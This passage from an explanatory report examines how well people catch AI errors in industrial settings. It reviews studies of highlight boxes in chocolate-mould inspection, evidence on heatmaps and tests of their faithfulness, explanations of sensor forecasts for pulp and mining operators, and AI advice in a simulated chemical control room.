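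When the AI missed a fault, people looked at the fault about equally often in the blocks with and without boxes (68.4 and 68.9 percent), which makes it a little more likely that the 8-point rise in mistakes on these misses was chance. People accepted correct "okay" verdicts about 0.2 seconds faster in the block with boxes, although those moulds looked the same in both blocks. This is some sign that they took the absence of a box as reassurance. Müller and colleagues suggest that this did no clear harm on misses because people had already found about half of the faults by the time reassurance could have cut their search short.

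Few participants passed the mould without searching any of it. Search times varied gradually from person to person, so the averages don't show the large differences between individuals. Some inspectors would probably handle misplaced highlights quite well.

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first study to link the effects of cues to how people search an image. Later work in radiology hasn't yet shown how wrong cues affect that search. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) tracked the gaze of three readers as they viewed chest X-rays with boxes drawn by AI, but its main analysis covered only correctly marked cases.

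If the box cuts the search short, one remedy is to show it later. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared showing marks together with the mammogram and showing them only after people had searched it themselves. Delayed marks led to fewer missed cancers overall, without increasing false alarms. When the marks were correct, however, people missed 11 percent of the cancers with delayed marks and 6 percent with immediate ones. Delaying the box would also lose much of the time saving, which may matter more in a chocolate factory than in a hospital.

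### Is this overreliance?

Müller and colleagues argue that their participants did not overrely on the AI. People who simply believed it would have quickly and correctly called every mould with a misplaced highlight faulty. They would also have rejected more of the sound moulds after false alarms. If the absence of a box had reassured them too much, they would have overlooked more of the faults that the AI missed. The first two points are convincing. The third is weaker because participants did overlook more of those faults in the second experiment, although the increase could be due to chance.

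When the highlight was in the wrong place, people overruled a correct verdict rather than accepting a wrong one. But they still gave the explanation too much weight. They treated the highlighted box as the AI's only evidence that the mould was defective, so when they saw no defect inside it, they rejected the verdict.

Müller and colleagues point out that this would be odd elsewhere. If an AI labels a photograph as a dog but highlights the grass, people would assume that something is wrong with the AI or the highlight, not that the picture has no dog in it. The difference is that anyone can see the dog immediately, whereas checking the other 80 bars takes several seconds.

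This leaves two possible reasons for the participants' behaviour. They may not have known that an explanation can be wrong when the verdict is right, in which case training might help. Or they may have known this and decided that a full search wasn't worth the effort, in which case the plant would need to change the display or the task. The experiments can't show which reason is correct, because nobody asked participants what they believed about the boxes.

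Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone can call behaviour overreliance without saying how much checking would be best. Extra searching takes time, and finding one bad bar among several hundred may not justify much of it.

When a box contained no defect, either the highlight was misplaced or the alarm was false. In the study's data, the two were equally common, so roughly half of these moulds were still faulty and the rest of the mould was clearly worth searching. Showing boxes raised the error rate on these moulds from about 19 to 30 percent.

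In a factory where only 1 percent of moulds are faulty, the same behaviour could be reasonable. Suppose that, as in the experiment, the AI raised a false alarm on 30 percent of sound moulds and misplaced the highlight on 15 percent of faulty ones. If an inspector then found no fault in the highlighted box, the chance that the mould was faulty would be only about 1 in 200. Few plants would accept that many false alarms, but even if the AI raised them on just 2 percent of sound moulds, the chance would still be only about 1 in 14. Whether the inspector should keep searching then depends on how much a faulty bar costs the company.

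### How many misplaced highlights are too many

Since well-placed boxes helped and misplaced ones hurt, a plant may want to know how often boxes can be wrong before they stop being worthwhile. The second experiment gives a rough answer for faulty moulds that the AI has flagged. A correct box lowered the error rate on them by 30.8 percentage points, and a misplaced box raised it by 24.8. If *m* is the share of these moulds with a misplaced box, the average reduction in errors is:

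reduction = 30.8 × (1 − *m*) − 24.8 × *m*

This is zero at the break-even point, where *m* is 30.8 ÷ 55.6, or about 55 percent. In the experiment, *m* was 15 out of 85, or 18 percent, and boxes reduced errors on flagged faulty moulds by about 21 points. With the smaller effects of the first experiment, the break-even point is 58 percent.

The estimate doesn't depend much on how the data are treated. Without boxes, correct detections and misplaced highlights were the same kind of trial, so the difference between their error rates (32.7 and 29.3 percent) is presumably due to chance. Using their combined rate of 32.1 percent for both moves the break-even point to 58 percent. If boxes really do make people overlook 8 percent more of the AI's misses, the break-even point moves to about 53 percent, assuming the AI misses as often as it did in the experiment.

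The tolerance of more than half assumes that people would respond to each box in the same way however often the boxes were wrong, which is almost certainly false. Inspectors who found every second box empty would soon stop trusting them, so correct boxes would help less and misplaced ones would do less harm. Earlier cueing research found both changes when cues became less reliable. The break-even point could then move in either direction, depending on whether the benefit or the harm shrank faster, but boxes that people ignore are useless in any case.

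At the other extreme, if boxes were almost always right, people would trust them, and each misplaced box would be more likely to mislead them than in the experiment. Suppose 1 percent of boxes were misplaced and people passed 90 percent of the faulty moulds with misplaced boxes. The boxes would still help on average, because people would make mistakes on only about 3 percent of flagged faulty moulds, compared with 32 percent without boxes.

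That average could hide a serious problem, though, because an explanation method might misplace highlights mainly on one type of fault, such as faint cracks near the rim. Inspectors would then pass nearly all of the faint cracks, even though the AI had flagged every one. A plant should therefore count misplaced highlights separately for each type of fault.

The effect of boxes also depends on how hard the faults are to see, and it is small when a fault is obvious. Both the benefit and the harm were more than twice as large in the second experiment, where every fault was a fracture, as in the first.

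### Students, frequent faults and simple images

The participants were 25 years old on average and took part for course credit or €8 an hour. An experienced inspector would presumably find more fractures without help and gain less from a correct box. The mammography results suggest that skilled people might even perform worse overall with help, but no one has tested this with chocolate. Experience might also keep inspectors from being misled by misplaced highlights if they have learned how the system tends to err.

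The five-second limit in the second experiment probably favoured the boxes. Without them, people took between three and four seconds per mould on average, close enough to the limit that they may have had to stop searching early. The researchers excluded the 4 percent of trials on which people ran out of time. They also replaced two participants who had found almost none of the faults without boxes, and who might have gained more from the boxes than anyone else. Replacing them makes sense in a study of how people search, but it would be harder to defend in a study of how much a display helps a workforce.

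Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories. *The message matters*, a study of cancer detection, reviews evidence that people, including expert mammogram readers, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Inspectors who rarely see a faulty mould would probably be even quicker to dismiss a "faulty" verdict after finding an empty box. Müller and colleagues note that plants that send inspectors only the uncertain cases may be an exception.

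The images were unusually simple too. In the second experiment, every bar was a copy of the same perfect bar, so any irregularity was a fault, and people could dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the box. In an X-ray image or on a rough metal casting, a harmless irregularity inside a box may look suspicious just because the box is there. Müller and colleagues think the simple images are why false alarms did no measurable harm in their experiments, while earlier studies often found them more damaging than misses. The simplicity may also explain why boxes helped even though the system was only 70 percent reliable, since automated aids often stop being useful at around that level.

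The chocolate study's result for false alarms is likely to apply to products with a clear standard, such as identical moulded parts. The harm from misplaced highlights seems more general, since studies of mammography and luggage screening found similar harm. Senoner and colleagues found that Siemens workers with heatmaps caught more AI errors, but their experiment didn't test misplaced highlights separately.

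Real chocolate also has more complicated faults. A mould can contain several at once, or the filling can show through across many bars, and the inspector has to judge how badly. The boxes in the experiments were always the same size and sat exactly on a single small defect, which is tidier than the output of most explanation methods.

### Later studies from the same group

Müller and colleagues briefly describe a study by the Dresden researchers, presented at a conference in 2023, in which the AI highlighted only some of the faults in a mould. A small group of participants stopped looking for more faults once they had seen a highlighted one. This is a problem if the plant wants to know everything that went wrong in production, but not if a single fault is enough to discard the mould.

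The original plan was much larger. According to DFG, the project was to include experiments on detecting an anomaly, classifying the fault and diagnosing its cause. For diagnosis, the explanation would show which process settings the AI had used. A field study would then check whether the results held for experts in a real plant.

Little of this work seems to have appeared as full papers. TU Dresden's *Romy Müller*, the first author's publication page, lists the 2023 talk and a 2025 poster on whether explainable AI can manipulate visual decisions, but no later full paper on chocolate inspection. The recent entries in TU Dresden's *Publikationen*, which runs to October 2026, don't include one either. The group has meanwhile studied similar questions on the railways. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* describes work on how people use explanations to judge whether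 an AI reliably detects obstacles on the track. Of the missing chocolate research, the field study with experts would be the most useful, because it could show whether people who inspect chocolate every day also stop searching when they find an empty box.

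## Choosing a visual explanation and checking that it is accurate

The chocolate study used boxes placed by hand. A plant needs software to generate its highlights, and there are many methods. Before choosing one, the plant should find out whether highlights help with the job its people do, and whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the AI's output depended on. It needs to check both, because a heatmap can describe the AI accurately and still be useless to the person looking at it.

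### When heatmaps help people

The broadest evidence on whether heatmaps help comes from Müller's review of 68 user studies, 47 of which compared performance with and without heatmaps. Of those 47, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study that found a benefit for some images and harm for others counts towards both.

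Results depended heavily on the task. In what Müller calls image-focused tasks, people answer a question about the image, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. In AI-focused tasks, they answer a question about the AI, such as whether its output is right or whether it has learned to rely on the wrong features. The counts below come from the list of studies in her appendix and exclude two that combined both kinds of task.

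| What people had to do | Studies | Found some benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI task: find a bug or a bias in the AI | 9 | 8 |
| AI task: decide whether to agree with an output | 4 | 2 |
| AI task: work out why the AI confuses certain classes | 4 | 0 |
| Other AI tasks, such as predicting the AI's output | 15 | 11 |
| Image task: learn to tell similar categories apart | 2 | 2 |
| Other image tasks | 13 | 3 |

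Heatmaps brought some benefit in 21 of 32 studies with AI tasks, but in only 5 of 15 with image tasks. Those five give little reason to expect heatmaps to help with inspection. Two used heatmaps to train people, who then classified new images better. The third showed only that people recognise fragments chosen by a heatmap more easily than random ones. In the fourth, a chess study, one heatmap method improved players' moves and two others made them worse. In the fifth, doctors with heatmaps diagnosed a diabetic eye disease more accurately when it was present but less accurately when it was absent.

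In AI tasks, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, perhaps because a heatmap that highlights the background reveals the AI's mistake on an image that looks easy. In image tasks, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. This is discouraging for oversight, since inspectors do an image task and need help most when the AI is wrong. It also fits the Siemens experiment, where most of the gain came from following correct outputs. However, the evidence on image tasks is thin, consisting mainly of the eye-disease study and a few studies of people learning what features the AI used.

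Asking inspectors "Is the AI right?" instead of "Is the product sound?" may not get around this. Rewording the question would turn one kind of task into the other, and Müller admits that the line between them is blurred. But heatmaps didn't do well on the closest AI task, which is deciding whether to agree with an output. Both studies that found a benefit come from one paper, which also found that heatmaps made people believe wrong outputs.

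### The missing inspection studies

None of the 68 studies used images from a factory. Eight used images that normally need an expert to interpret them. Six of these used medical images, one used sonar images of mines and one used chess positions. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, before the Siemens experiment came out, and excluded simulated explanations such as the boxes in the chocolate study. She also excluded several studies in which people searched for a target, because these compared an AI with explanations to no AI at all.

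The review therefore provides little evidence about searching for small faults, which many inspectors do. Müller thinks heatmaps have a fair chance of helping there, because they show where something is, and that is often what the inspector needs to find out. Heatmaps helped much less when people already knew where to look. For example, they didn't help people guess the age of a face, presumably because the hard part is estimating years from wrinkles. The same would apply to an inspector judging whether a coating's colour is within tolerance.

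The studies also vary a lot in quality. Only 53 percent reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and few separated the AI's misses from its false alarms.

### Expertise, comparisons and the choice of method

Professionals classifying images from their own field usually gained nothing from heatmaps. Experts looking for mines in sonar images were no more accurate with them and took longer. In the one study of how the effect depends on expertise in the task, the best display differed between groups. More experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with a scheme that used red for a fracture and blue for none. Knowing about AI didn't make up for heatmaps that suited the task poorly, since AI experts gained no more from them than laypeople did when classifying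 everyday objects.

Heatmaps tend to look more useful when the comparison is weak. Some studies compared people's performance only with random guessing, and even then people with heatmaps didn't do better in every condition. A confidence score, which shows how sure the AI is, provides a more demanding comparison. Adding heatmaps to such a score improved performance in some studies but made no difference or worsened it in others. In one study, heatmaps led people to agree more with low-confidence outputs and less with high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a plant would want.

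Ordinary heatmaps performed worse in about three quarters of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. Müller warns that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method. Still, adding information about what the AI recognised in the highlighted area, for example by showing similar images, generally worked better than showing only the location.

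The choice of heatmap method mattered less than one might expect. Of 38 studies that used more than one version, 18 found differences in performance, 9 found none and the rest didn't compare them. Differences were most common when people saw only the highlighted fragments of an image, which is not how people inspect products. Even deliberately distorted heatmaps often did no measurable harm.

A factory's choice of method still matters. The accuracy of a heatmap matters little when people don't need to know where to look, but misplaced highlights did serious harm in the chocolate study, where people did need to know. The choice also mattered in some of the AI tasks. When people had to report whether an AI relied on a flaw in its data, the widely used method Grad-CAM helped, but people shown Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

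### Separate tests for inspectors and engineers

At least two groups of people in a factory might use heatmaps. Inspectors judge individual products, and engineers decide whether the model is fit to use. A heatmap that helps engineers notice that a model has learned to associate defects with a smudge on the lens may not help inspectors, so a successful test with one group is weak evidence that the heatmap will help the other.

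The test for inspectors is the one described earlier, in which people judge products with and without the heatmap. Engineers need a different test, in which they judge whole models. They could examine several versions of the model, some deliberately flawed, and decide which to approve. The test would measure the share of flawed models they reject and the share of sound models they approve.

In two experiments of roughly this kind in Müller's review, heatmaps made people less willing to recommend a flawed AI for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one, though people still didn't fully reject the flawed one. In one of the experiments, heatmaps helped when the AI relied on a misleading pattern in its data, but not when its training data had wrong labels or when the images were unlike any it had been trained on. The planted flaws should therefore include several kinds that the plant considers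 likely. Some models should have more than one flaw, because developers in an interview study tended to stop searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples.

Engineers also need a clear standard to judge against. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, had participants rate a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. The instructions said that the AI could only detect people, not judge danger. Yet where the people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings more than anything else Müller varied. An engineer might similarly mark down a scratch detector for missing a dangerous crack. The crack is useful to know about when assessing the production line, but penalizing the detector for missing it would distort a comparison of two scratch detectors. Counting errors against a written specification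 is safer than asking for an overall rating.

### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

A heatmap is faithful if the highlighted pixels drive the AI's output. It is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, such as the defect. Overlap with defects that someone has outlined is easy to measure, but it is a poor test of faithfulness. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, nobody can outline the evidence the AI used, because that evidence is internal to the model. If the AI relies on the background, a faithful heatmap will highlight the background and overlap little with the defect.

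The usual alternative is a deletion test. Software blanks out the pixels in order of importance according to the heatmap, starting with the most important, and records the AI's confidence in its original output at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion score = average confidence as the share of deleted pixels goes from 0 to 100 percent

Suppose the AI starts out fully confident that a board is faulty. If its confidence falls steadily to zero as the first 10 percent of pixels are removed, the score is 0.05, and the heatmap has found the pixels that matter. If its confidence stays at 100 percent until only the last 10 percent of pixels remain, then falls steadily to zero, the score is 0.95. An insertion test instead starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

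Both tests can mislead because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything the AI saw in training. The AI's confidence may drop because the image looks strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that different tests rank the same methods differently. It also cites Poppi and colleagues, who made a deliberately absurd heatmap that outscored leading methods on existing tests. Another check is to scramble the model's learned parameters and see whether the heatmap changes. According to the survey, many methods produce much the same heatmap afterwards, so those heatmaps can't be showing what the model learned.

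### The 2026 audit of heatmaps for industrial inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied these tests to industrial images, mainly wafer maps, which show the good and faulty chips on a silicon wafer. The AI had to classify the pattern of faulty chips, such as a ring or a scratch, or report that there was none. The dataset has about 173,000 labelled maps in nine classes.

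The researchers trained four models and paired each with a heatmap method thought to suit it. They used Grad-CAM for ResNet18 (with added attention modules), DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny, which all keep a coarse map of the image up to their last stage. Grad-CAM uses this map to identify the regions that most raised the score for the chosen class. They used Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, which cuts the image into small patches and combines information from them into a single summary. Attention Rollout traces how much each patch contributed to that summary across all the layers.

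Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which works with any model. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and marks the areas that tend to be visible when the model's confidence is high. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for one trained version of each model. The accuracy figures are averages over three versions.

| Model and heatmap method | Balanced accuracy | Heatmap | Random order | RISE | Heatmap, with pixels blurred instead of blanked |
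|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

For the two most accurate models, deleting pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM was no better than deleting them at random. The ResNet18 heatmaps had almost the same blob in the upper left corner whatever the wafer looked like. When the software laid the heatmap over the wafer map, the pattern underneath showed through and the heatmap seemed to respond to the defect, so anyone judging by eye could easily have approved it.

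Jia and colleagues argue that a heatmap method is more likely to be faithful when it reads directly from the mechanism that produces the model's output. Their best evidence comes from ViT-Tiny, where Grad-CAM scored 0.49, about the same as random order, while Attention Rollout averaged 0.21 over three versions of the model (lower is better). This suggests that the good score came from the method and not just from the model. ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain the result either, because the ranking stayed the same on 140 maps that all four models had classified correctly.

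They recommend Grad-CAM for models that keep a map of the image to the end and Attention Rollout for models like ViT-Tiny. The wafer results support only the advice about Attention Rollout, since Grad-CAM did barely better than chance on Swin-Tiny and no better on the other two. This may be partly because the images were only 64 pixels wide, and the map that Grad-CAM used from Swin-Tiny had just four cells.

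RISE scored far better than the other methods, but the comparison favours it because RISE finds important pixels by blanking parts of the image, and the deletion test checks them by doing the same. RISE is also slow because it runs the model many times per image (4,000 in Jia and colleagues' study). *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) reports 0.06 seconds per run for a small inspection model on an ordinary processor. At that speed, one RISE heatmap would take four minutes, which is fine for an occasional audit but too slow for a production line.

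The last column of the table shows that the ranking depends on how pixels are removed. When the researchers blurred pixels instead of blanking them, ViT-Tiny went from best to nearly worst. They prefer blanking for wafer maps because a value of zero means that there is no chip, while blurring may leave traces of the defect. That is reasonable, but a deletion score is hard to interpret unless the report also states how pixels were removed and gives the score for removing them in random order.

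The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and metal nuts. The models only had to separate good items from defective ones, and they had already been trained on a large set of everyday photographs. Among the paired methods, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best score (0.41) and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst (0.77). RISE now beat the paired method only for ViT-Tiny. These results come from one trained version of each model, so the exact order may not hold. But the change is large enough that a plant should test its own model on its own images rather than rely on a published ranking.

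### Why faithful heatmaps may not help, and helpful ones may not be faithful

On the MVTec photographs, Attention Rollout had the worst deletion score but overlapped best with the actual defects. Its overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.24, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the other paired methods. All these values are low partly because the researchers counted half of every image as highlighted. An inspector looking for the defect might prefer this heatmap, but it is a poor choice for an engineer who wants to know what the model relies on.

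*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because heatmaps are meant for people. This has some merit for inspectors checking a correct alarm, since they mostly need to find the defect. But a false alarm has no defect to highlight, and the inspector needs to see what set it off, which only a faithful heatmap can show. Putting plausibility first is also dangerous for engineers, because a heatmap that always marks the defect would look right even when the model had relied on a smudge beside it, hiding the problem.

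A heatmap can also be faithful without being useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three measures of faithfulness, including deletion and insertion, were poor predictors of how useful heatmaps were to people. This is likely because a heatmap shows which area the AI used but not how it interpreted that area. In the studies Müller reviewed, heatmaps didn't help people understand why an AI confused two similar species of fox, and they looked almost identical whether the AI was right or wrong. If an inspection model sometimes mistakes a harmless flow mark for a crack, a perfectly faithful heatmap will highlight the mark whether the model is right or wrong, and the inspector still has to tell a flow mark from a crack.

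It therefore makes sense to run the faithfulness tests first, because they take little effort and can rule out heatmaps that are no better than random, and then to test the remaining heatmaps with people. For oversight, the plant should calculate the deletion score separately for the AI's errors, because a method that is faithful on the many correct outputs could score well on average and still be misleading on the few wrong ones.

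### What developers of inspection systems test

Jia and colleagues note that the great majority of papers on industrial inspection show a few heatmaps that highlight the right region but don't check whether those pixels drive the model's output. Their own audit goes further, but it didn't include any users. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, compares methods by fidelity, robustness, complexity and how well they locate defects. None of these criteria measures people's decisions, and the review leaves user-centred validation to future work.

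Some studies are exceptions. Stropeni and colleagues, as described earlier, had people judge whether an inspection AI was right. Truss and colleagues tested written explanations of heatmaps and charts with people. They measured ratings and the time spent on each page, but not whether people caught errors. The gains were largest among people with the least experience of AI explanations, who are presumably the least likely to notice when a written explanation is wrong.

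Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya built a system that classifies six types of defect on steel surfaces, adds a Grad-CAM heatmap and has a language model write a short inspection report. The classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images. A typical evaluation doesn't include tests on disturbed images, where its accuracy fell to 88 percent with mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, and to below 40 percent with stronger disturbances.

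Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya also checked 100 written reports automatically, and all of them passed. But the check compared each report with the classifier's output, so a report that described the wrong defect would also pass if the classifier had made the same mistake. The check is useful for testing whether the language model adds details that aren't in the classifier's output, but it can't show whether a report helps a reader notice that the classifier is wrong.

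That matters because the system sends an image to a human reviewer whenever the classifier's confidence is below 90 percent, which happened for 237 of the 270 images. A reviewer would have had to find both errors among those 237, and the evaluation didn't test whether reviewers could do this with or without the heatmap and report. Both errors were among the 14 images with a confidence below 60 percent, so the confidence score alone would have narrowed the search considerably. Two errors are too few to set a threshold by, but a user study of this system should include a group that sees only the diagnosis and the confidence score.

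## Explanations of sensor data for process operators and maintenance staff

Process operators and maintenance technicians mostly work with sensor readings, so the explanations they get name variables, such as a flow rate or an oil temperature. An inspector can check a heatmap by looking for a defect in the marked area, but an operator can't tell from the flow rate alone whether the AI was right to rely on it.

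### Why sensor explanations are hard to check

Suppose an AI forecasts a drop in paper pulp quality, based mostly on the temperature in the digester, the vessel where chemicals break down wood. The operator can confirm that the temperature is 168 degrees. To judge the forecast, they also need to know whether that is high for this kind of wood, how long it has been that high, what else has changed and whether the sensor is working, and they have to open another graph to answer each question.

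Sensor readings in a plant also tend to change together. An AI can forecast well from a variable that has no effect of its own, such as a pump's power consumption, because it rises and falls with the flow. An accurate explanation of the AI may therefore highlight a variable that the operator knows is harmless.

Causes also take time to show their effects. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describe this with the time constant, τ, which measures how slowly a process responds to a change. In the simplest kind of process, the share of the final effect visible after time *t* is:

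share = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

If a first-order process has a time constant (τ) of two hours, an operator who changes a setting sees 39 percent of the effect after one hour, 63 percent after two and 95 percent after six. Other things will have changed by then, so it is hard to tell whether the AI gave bad advice. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes work with pulp operators whose adjustments typically took several hours to have an effect. One operator said that when colleagues disagree about what to do, it is often very hard to know whose idea is better.

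The delay also makes AI errors harder to define. A forecast is always off by some amount, so researchers have to decide how far off counts as wrong. If an operator acts on a correct warning and prevents the drop in quality, the forecast will look wrong afterwards.

Perhaps because of such difficulties, most research on explanations has used images. Brorsson and colleagues note that some researchers advise against testing explanations of time-series data with users.

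### Operators in copper mining and pulp making

The European research project EXPLAIN tested such explanations with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked in copper mining, where the AI forecast the results of flotation, which uses air bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground ore. Six worked in pulp making, where the AI forecast the Kappa number, which measures how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) is left in the pulp.

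The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that weights its inputs as it makes a forecast. The prototype showed operators the forecast, the precision of earlier forecasts and a matrix of each sensor's importance. They could also open graphs of individual sensors, which marked the moments given the most weight in the forecast.

For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room. Operators first explored the display while describing what they thought it showed. The researchers then covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations, a form of the forward simulation described earlier. They used interview questions and a five-point questionnaire to measure satisfaction, but the published findings are mostly about what operators said and did.

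In the study by Brorsson and colleagues, only 4 of 13 operators used the explanations to predict the hidden forecast, two of seven in pulp making and two of six in mining. These group sizes don't match the six and eight participants listed elsewhere in the paper. The other operators used the sensors they normally rely on to predict where the process was heading. All eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they wanted, and it took several follow-up questions to discover that the display lacked sensors they used every day.

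Interviews in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) help explain why so few operators used the explanations. Most didn't understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew little about AI often thought an important variable was one that would cause the predicted change, so they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, although recent values of a quantity help predict the next ones. The mining model also used the day of the month, which made no sense to people who think in terms of ore and chemicals.

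Operators sometimes misread the precision display too, taking its ranges for limits the process should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally didn't use the ranges to judge the forecast. Most also thought the AI adjusted the important variables by itself to improve its results, and a few believed it could control the plant. That last belief could be dangerous, because an operator who holds it may wait for the AI to correct a problem.

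The importance matrix had one clear use, guiding operators to the sensors worth opening first. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough, because operators needed explanations suited to their own knowledge and the situation. They recommend stating clearly what the model can do, showing its accuracy, considering other kinds of explanation (such as causal effects), and letting operators arrange the data as they do in their normal work.

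Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing operators the variables they consider essential gives them a basis for judging a forecast, even if the model doesn't rely on those variables. This would help operators judge the process, but it is risky for oversight because it could make a forecast look well founded when it depended on a broken sensor. It would be safer to show both the operators' usual variables and the model's actual inputs, and to label them clearly.

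### What the EXPLAIN evaluations can show about error catching

In the evaluations, most of these operators could not read the explanation correctly, which they would need to do to catch errors by checking it. Since the participants were real operators looking at data from their own kind of process, this is a serious warning for anyone planning to install a similar display.

These results can't show how many forecast errors operators would catch. Participants didn't have to accept or reject forecasts, the researchers didn't select forecasts known to be wrong, and there was no comparison group without explanations. Operators who ignored the importance matrix might still have caught most bad forecasts using their own methods.

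Forward simulation tests whether operators can predict the AI's output, so it can penalise good judgement. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the AI to forecast a sharp fall in Kappa, and the operator correctly predicts that Kappa will stay level. The operator's answer counts as wrong, although the same judgement would let them catch the AI's error in the control room. When the AI's forecast is right, an operator can pass the test by predicting the process without looking at the explanation.

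Brorsson and colleagues recommend including both correct and incorrect forecasts in future tests, which would distinguish operators' ability to predict the AI from their ability to predict the process. It would also make it fairly easy to test properly whether operators catch the AI's errors. The plant's archive records what happened after each forecast, so researchers could replay past situations, show the forecast with or without its explanation and ask operators whether they would act on it. They could do this without waiting six hours for the outcome or putting the plant at risk.

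Hashmati and colleagues interviewed five pulp operators who had already used an explanation interface that proved unsuccessful. The operators wanted short, direct exchanges with the AI, and one suggested that the AI might ask a question back or propose a different action.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that suggested what people should do in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them studying chemical engineering at master's level. All of them had alarms, production graphs and on-screen procedures. 25 of them also saw the AI's suggestions in a box on the screen, while the other 23 worked without it.

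The AI looked for readings that were plausible separately but unlikely together. It calculated:

conflict = log(product of the separate probabilities ÷ probability of the combination)

Suppose automatic control is on 90 percent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10 percent of the time, but the two occur together only 1 percent of the time. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.01, or 9, so the logarithm is positive and the AI searches for a fault that would explain the combination.

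It then compared possible actions using a model built from the plant's physical equations, which predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps:

expected value of an action = sum of (value of each outcome × its probability)

In the model, for example, a tank explosion cost about a million dollars. This first model worked with ranges, so a second model, trained by trial and error in the simulator, suggested an exact setting. The box showed this setting only if it fell within the first model's range. In one case, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the suggested setting was 5.6.

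Participants went through three scenarios. In one, the automatic control of the tank pressure failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump power. In the hardest, a cooling problem required a technician on site, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

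The table shows average times for the 21 people in each group whose data the researchers analysed. The times are presumably in seconds, since each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

| What failed | First step, no AI | First step, with AI | Corrective action, no AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
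| Cooling control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with the AI took the first step much sooner in both nitrogen scenarios, and took the corrective action significantly sooner when the supply failed. The other differences could be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the AI in the nitrogen scenarios, but they based this on speed too. They ranked people by how quickly they cleared the alarm and classed the slower half as poor, even those who kept the plant safe.

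*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment and found that the two groups recovered the plant about equally well, with nearly the same consequences, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor. People with the AI were faster, had fewer alarms and kept closer to the settings in the operating manual, but these advantages didn't clearly lead to better outcomes.

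The evidence on workload is weaker than the abstract by Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggests. The overall score on the NASA Task Load Index didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). People with the AI reported less frustration, but that was one of six ratings, so a single significant difference could well be due to chance. Heart rates were slightly lower with the AI, but that difference was borderline.

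### Less awareness of the plant

More worryingly, people with the AI scored lower on questions testing their situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and where it is heading. Abbas and colleagues asked participants these questions during each scenario and had them rate their own awareness afterwards. Scores with the AI were significantly lower for monitoring and intervening, and slightly but not significantly lower for planning. Participants' own ratings showed no significant difference, so ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, but they report lower scores in their results section.

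Eye-tracking suggests that this happened because people with the AI tended to look at its suggestions rather than the written procedure during a critical alarm. They also opened fewer of the detailed screens for parts of the plant. Some, however, compared the AI's advice with the procedure before acting.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to overreliance. This is plausible in the everyday sense of the word, but the experiment didn't deliberately include bad advice that people could have accepted. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended setting as the best one and counted any departure from it as human error, so an operator who rejected a bad recommendation would have scored badly.

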